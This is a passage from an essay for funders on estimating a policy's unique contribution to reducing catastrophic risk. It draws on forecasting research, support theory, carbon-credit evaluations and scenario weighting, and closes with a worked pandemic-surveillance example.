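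Forecasts don't get rid of counterfactuals altogether. The essay *counterfactual catastrophes* relays an argument from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, that every causal claim contains one. Saying that a cat knocked a cup off a table implies that the cup would still be there without the cat. Coverage involves the same kind of claim, because it concerns what a safeguard would have stopped if the policy had not existed. An arrival date often involves no such claim, because if the policy doesn't affect a vaccine's development, the vaccine arrives on the same day either way and everyone can see when. But if the policy makes other people speed up or ease off, nobody will ever observe when the vaccine would have arrived without it, so D is again partly a guess.

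### When splitting an estimate helps

Splitting a hard estimate into parts can make it worse, though people often recommend it. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities listed in almanacs. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated several components and multiplied them. The table gives the typical error for seven of the ten quantities, where a factor of 2 means the answer was twice or half the true value.

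| Quantity (United States unless stated) | Error when estimated directly | Error when split |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 times | 1.9 times |
| World wheat harvest | 46 times | 6.9 times |
| Land area | 34 times | 1.7 times |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 times | 11 times |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 times | 20 times |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 times | 47 times |
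| Number of presidents | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly twentyfold, but they calculated this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing one by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

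They conclude that splitting a quantity into parts is worthwhile when the quantity is both extreme and very uncertain, and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The wheat harvest met these conditions, but the number of Argentine immigrants did not, because participants disagreed about each part as much as they did about the answer. Some were wrong about the population of the United States, typically by a factor of two. A funder can avoid such errors by looking up whatever is already known.

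U is usually both extreme and uncertain, but it is extreme because it is very small, whereas all the extreme quantities in the experiment were large. Some evidence suggests that people are also bad at judging tiny chances. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited a public survey in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people gave odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and practised forecasters were probably less affected, but that researchers had hardly studied forecasts of low probabilities.

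Splitting U into G and the unique share solves only part of this problem. The unique share should be easier to estimate, because it depends on arrival dates and coverage, which are ordinary-sized numbers. But G still depends on a baseline risk that may be tiny, and we need both to get U.

MacGregor and Armstrong also warn against splitting when the errors in the parts push the result in the same direction, because they multiply, as with the four numbers behind G. Someone enthusiastic about a policy is likely to overstate U this way, by estimating G too high and D too low. Overstating G by half and putting D at 60% when it is 80% overstates U threefold. The funder can reduce this danger by having different people estimate G and D, ideally without telling those estimating D what the policy is.

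Research on business and transport statistics is more encouraging. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, report that splitting reduced forecasting errors by an average of 35% in earlier studies. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, split series such as airline revenues into parts with different causes. This more than halved the error in nine series that at least partly met the paper's conditions, but had little effect in three that did not. G and D also have largely different causes, since one depends on the hazard and the policy and the other on what other people do. But these series had 16 to 56 years of data, which no existential-risk policy has, and Armstrong co-wrote all three papers.

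### How listing possibilities changes the total

People tend to judge a possibility as more likely when someone describes it in more detail. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that listing the ways an event could happen makes it seem more likely, partly because the list reminds people of things they had overlooked, and that listing the alternatives makes it seem less likely.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this by describing a patient with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name. Those three and "none of the above" together covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above", but received 69%.

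When people are asked about uniqueness directly, every later safeguard is left in an unlisted "anything else". If they discount unlisted possibilities, they will underestimate displacement and overestimate U. Suppose listing later safeguards raised a funder's estimate of D from 50% to 69%, as the longer list did with the doctors' estimates. The unique share would then fall from 50% to 31%.

Lists can also push the estimate too far the other way. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv to each judge the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart-attack patient, from dying in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. The average answers added up to 164%, although exactly one of the outcomes had to happen. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports the same kind of excess in other medical cases, and the excess was significantly larger with longer lists.

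The risk of double-counting is greatest when separate experts each estimate how much of the policy's work one safeguard would cover, and the funder adds up their answers. Three safeguards that each cover half would seem to displace 150% of G. If their gaps are independent, they leave 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, uncovered, so D is 87.5%. If they share the same gaps, D could be as low as 50%.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a possible explanation for these excesses, which also suggests why splitting might help with small chances. In the model, people judge a probability by imagining a few cases and counting how many have a certain outcome. They then move the answer towards 50% because the sample is small. If someone imagines ten cases and adjusts as though they had seen one more case with each outcome, they judge a 1% chance to be about 9% on average. If that 1% is the product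 of two 10% chances, they judge each to be about 17% on average, and multiplying these gives roughly 3%, which is still too high but much closer. The ten cases are only an illustration, and someone who calculates a risk from data isn't guessing in this way.

Breaking up a probability can make the total seem smaller. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* found that people judged an outcome less likely when they saw several separate probabilities for it than when they saw one overall figure. People who mentioned the total when explaining their answers didn't show this effect, so writing out the sum may be enough to prevent the mistake.

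Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. If a grant proposal lists five ways the policy could prevent a catastrophe, whoever estimates D should describe the later safeguards just as fully.

### What happened to certified carbon savings

Carbon markets show how inaccurate claims about unique effects can prove when someone later checks them. A carbon credit certifies that a tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, would have reached the atmosphere without a project. Developers calculate the reduction using approved methods, and an outside auditor checks it.

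*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) compared 972 million credits with the results of studies that used control groups or other credible comparisons. It estimates that about 812 million of the credits did not represent real reductions, leaving about 16% that did.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
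|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | None detected | Developers would probably have built the wind farms anyway |
| Forest management in the United States | None detected | Owners were already cutting less timber than the regional average used as a baseline |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overstated how much people used the stoves and how much fuel they saved |
| Destroying the gas SF6 | 16% | Factories made more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it |
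| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Baselines predicted unrealistic amounts of deforestation |
| Destroying the gas HFC-23 | 68% | The same as for SF6, but on a smaller scale |

Probst and colleagues calculate the share of credits that were real by multiplying the emissions a project cuts by the fraction of the project that would not have happened without the credits, then dividing by the number of credits. The numerator has the same form as G × (1 − D), and separating its two factors shows where each type of project went wrong. The wind farms produced clean power, so they failed mainly because of displacement. Factories had no commercial reason to destroy HFC-23 unless somebody paid them, so displacement was low and the problem was an inflated baseline. The overall share alone wouldn't show which of these problems needed fixing.

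This record is not a fair test of direct estimates against split ones, though, because the certification rules already required developers to estimate the reduction and to show that the project depended on the credits. Developers earned more by claiming more, and the rules often let them choose favourable data, so both parts could be wrong. Grant applicants have a similar reason to overstate G and understate D, so splitting the estimate won't protect a funder who takes both numbers from them.

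Adverse selection is a danger even if everyone is honest. The American forest owners could earn credits without changing anything, which made the scheme most attractive to those already cutting little. Similarly, policies that are ready to start immediately may reach a funder first because other people already support them, and these are the policies somebody else is most likely to pay for.

Careful measurement doesn't settle the matter for individual projects either. Two research teams compared the same 26 forest projects with control areas. One estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other 18.5%, so both found that most were worthless. They agreed much less about which projects had worked, with a correlation of only 0.4 between their results for individual projects. Existential-risk funders have no control areas, so they should expect to do worse.

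### When displacement is almost total

A small error in D matters much more when D is high. If D is 0.9 ± 0.05, the unique share could be from 5% to 15%, a threefold range. With the same error around a D of 0.3, the unique share ranges only from 65% to 75%.

When a replacement is nearly certain, it is better to estimate the gap in protection that the replacement would leave. Suppose a policy removes 0.01 pp of risk each year, and a replacement will arrive four to six years later and miss 3% to 5% of what the policy would have stopped. Over a century, the policy uniquely provides the equivalent of 7 to 11 years of protection, so U is about 0.07 to 0.11 pp. D is then between 89% and 93%, and few people could guess it that precisely. The gap is also easier to check, since a funder can ask engineers what might delay the replacement or which cases it would miss.

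Estimating D more precisely isn't always worth the effort. If G could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3 pp, U already has a tenfold range before the funder considers displacement. Adding a threefold range for the unique share widens that to only about thirteenfold if the errors are independent. D matters more when a funder compares two policies against the same hazard, because any mistake in the baseline affects both equally.

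### When the two parts move together

In the earlier example of a large, obvious risk that others would soon tackle, multiplying the averages of G and the unique share made U nearly three times too high. Doing so can also make U too low, as it would with two equally likely worlds like these. In one, governments cooperate, so the risk is small and somebody else would soon deal with most of it. In the other, governments neglect the danger, so the risk is large and others are unlikely to deal with it.

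| | Overall reduction (G) | Displacement (D) | Unique reduction (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments cooperate | 1 pp | 0.9 | 0.1 pp |
| Governments neglect the danger | 5 pp | 0.1 | 4.5 pp |
| Average | 3 pp | 0.5 | 2.3 pp |

The expected U is 2.3 pp, but multiplying the average G by one minus the average D gives only 1.5 pp. In general:

Expected U = average G × (1 − average D) − covariance of G and D

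The covariance is positive if G and D tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. It was positive in the earlier example, but here it is −0.8 pp, which accounts for the difference. The funder therefore has to ask why a risk might be large. The averages overstate U if danger attracts help, and understate it if the danger is large because nobody is helping.

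Averaging also distorts costs. Sempere's mean cost for AI safety work is about $94 billion per 0.01 pp, which is 3,500 times his median, because his model includes cases where the community spent a lot and achieved almost nothing. If we average the risk reduction per dollar instead, the cost comes to about $7 million per 0.01 pp. This is the right average for a funder with a fixed budget, since it gives the expected risk reduction the budget would buy.

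### A procedure for funders

1. Choose a period and a baseline. If D will be applied later, the baseline must leave out future safeguards, or the funder will discount twice for the same response.
2. Write down a direct estimate of U before doing any calculation, and put it aside.
3. Estimate G from the baseline, the share of the risk the policy can reach, the chance that it goes ahead and its effect if it does.
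4. List the later safeguards in as much detail as the policy itself.
5. Choose a few scenarios in which G and D would differ, with probabilities that add up to 100%. Estimate G again in each one, along with when each safeguard would arrive and how much it would cover.
6. Multiply G by the unique share within each scenario, then average the results.
7. Compare the answer with the direct estimate.

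The 1997 paper *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* describes a general version of steps 5 and 6, in which forecasters estimate an unknown quantity under each of several conditions and weight each estimate by how likely its condition is. Two or three scenarios will usually be enough here, because each new one requires another full set of guesses.

For the sewage network, G was 0.36 percentage points over a century, from a baseline risk of 4%. Later, other governments may build their own networks, and somebody may develop a vaccine that works against most viruses. Suppose these two safeguards fail independently.

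| | Cooperative world | Neglectful world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 40% |
| Baseline risk | 3% | 5.5% |
| G | 0.27 pp | 0.50 pp |
| Other networks | Year 10, covering 90% | Year 40, covering 50% |
| Vaccine | Year 30, covering 80% | Year 60, covering 80% |
| Unique share | 13% | 54% |
| U | 0.04 pp | 0.27 pp |

In the cooperative world, everything the network averts is unique for the first 10 years. Other networks leave a tenth of it unique for the next 20 years, and the vaccine reduces that to a fiftieth for the last 70. This is equivalent to 13.4 full years out of 100. The same method gives 54 years in the neglectful world. Weighting the worlds by their probabilities gives an expected U of about 0.13 pp, or 36% of the average G. More than four-fifths of the expected U comes from the neglectful world, so better information about that world would help most.

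To estimate uniqueness directly, the funder could adapt Shulman and Thornley's thought experiment and ask people in how many of 10,000 worlds the network would prevent a catastrophe that nothing else would have prevented. *Support Theory* found that the way an event is described distorts people's answers less when they judge frequencies instead of probabilities. The calculation implies 13 worlds. If someone says 50, which is more than the 36 that G allows, either G is too low or they expect the network to bring about other safeguards as well. If they say 2, they may know of a safeguard that the list leaves out.

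When the two estimates disagree, it is better to find the cause than to split the difference, because a compromise hides any mistake that one of the methods has exposed. MacGregor and Armstrong cite an earlier experiment in which people who had estimated the same quantity by two methods generally settled on a figure in between.

MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking several people for both kinds of estimate, and keeping the direct one if people disagree about it less. Their own results show why a funder shouldn't follow this rule mechanically. Participants who estimated the number of car accidents directly agreed more closely than those who split the question. The middle half of the direct answers ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, but the true number was 24.1 million. Following the rule would have meant keeping the direct estimates, which were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and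 discarding the split ones, which were wrong by less than a factor of 2.
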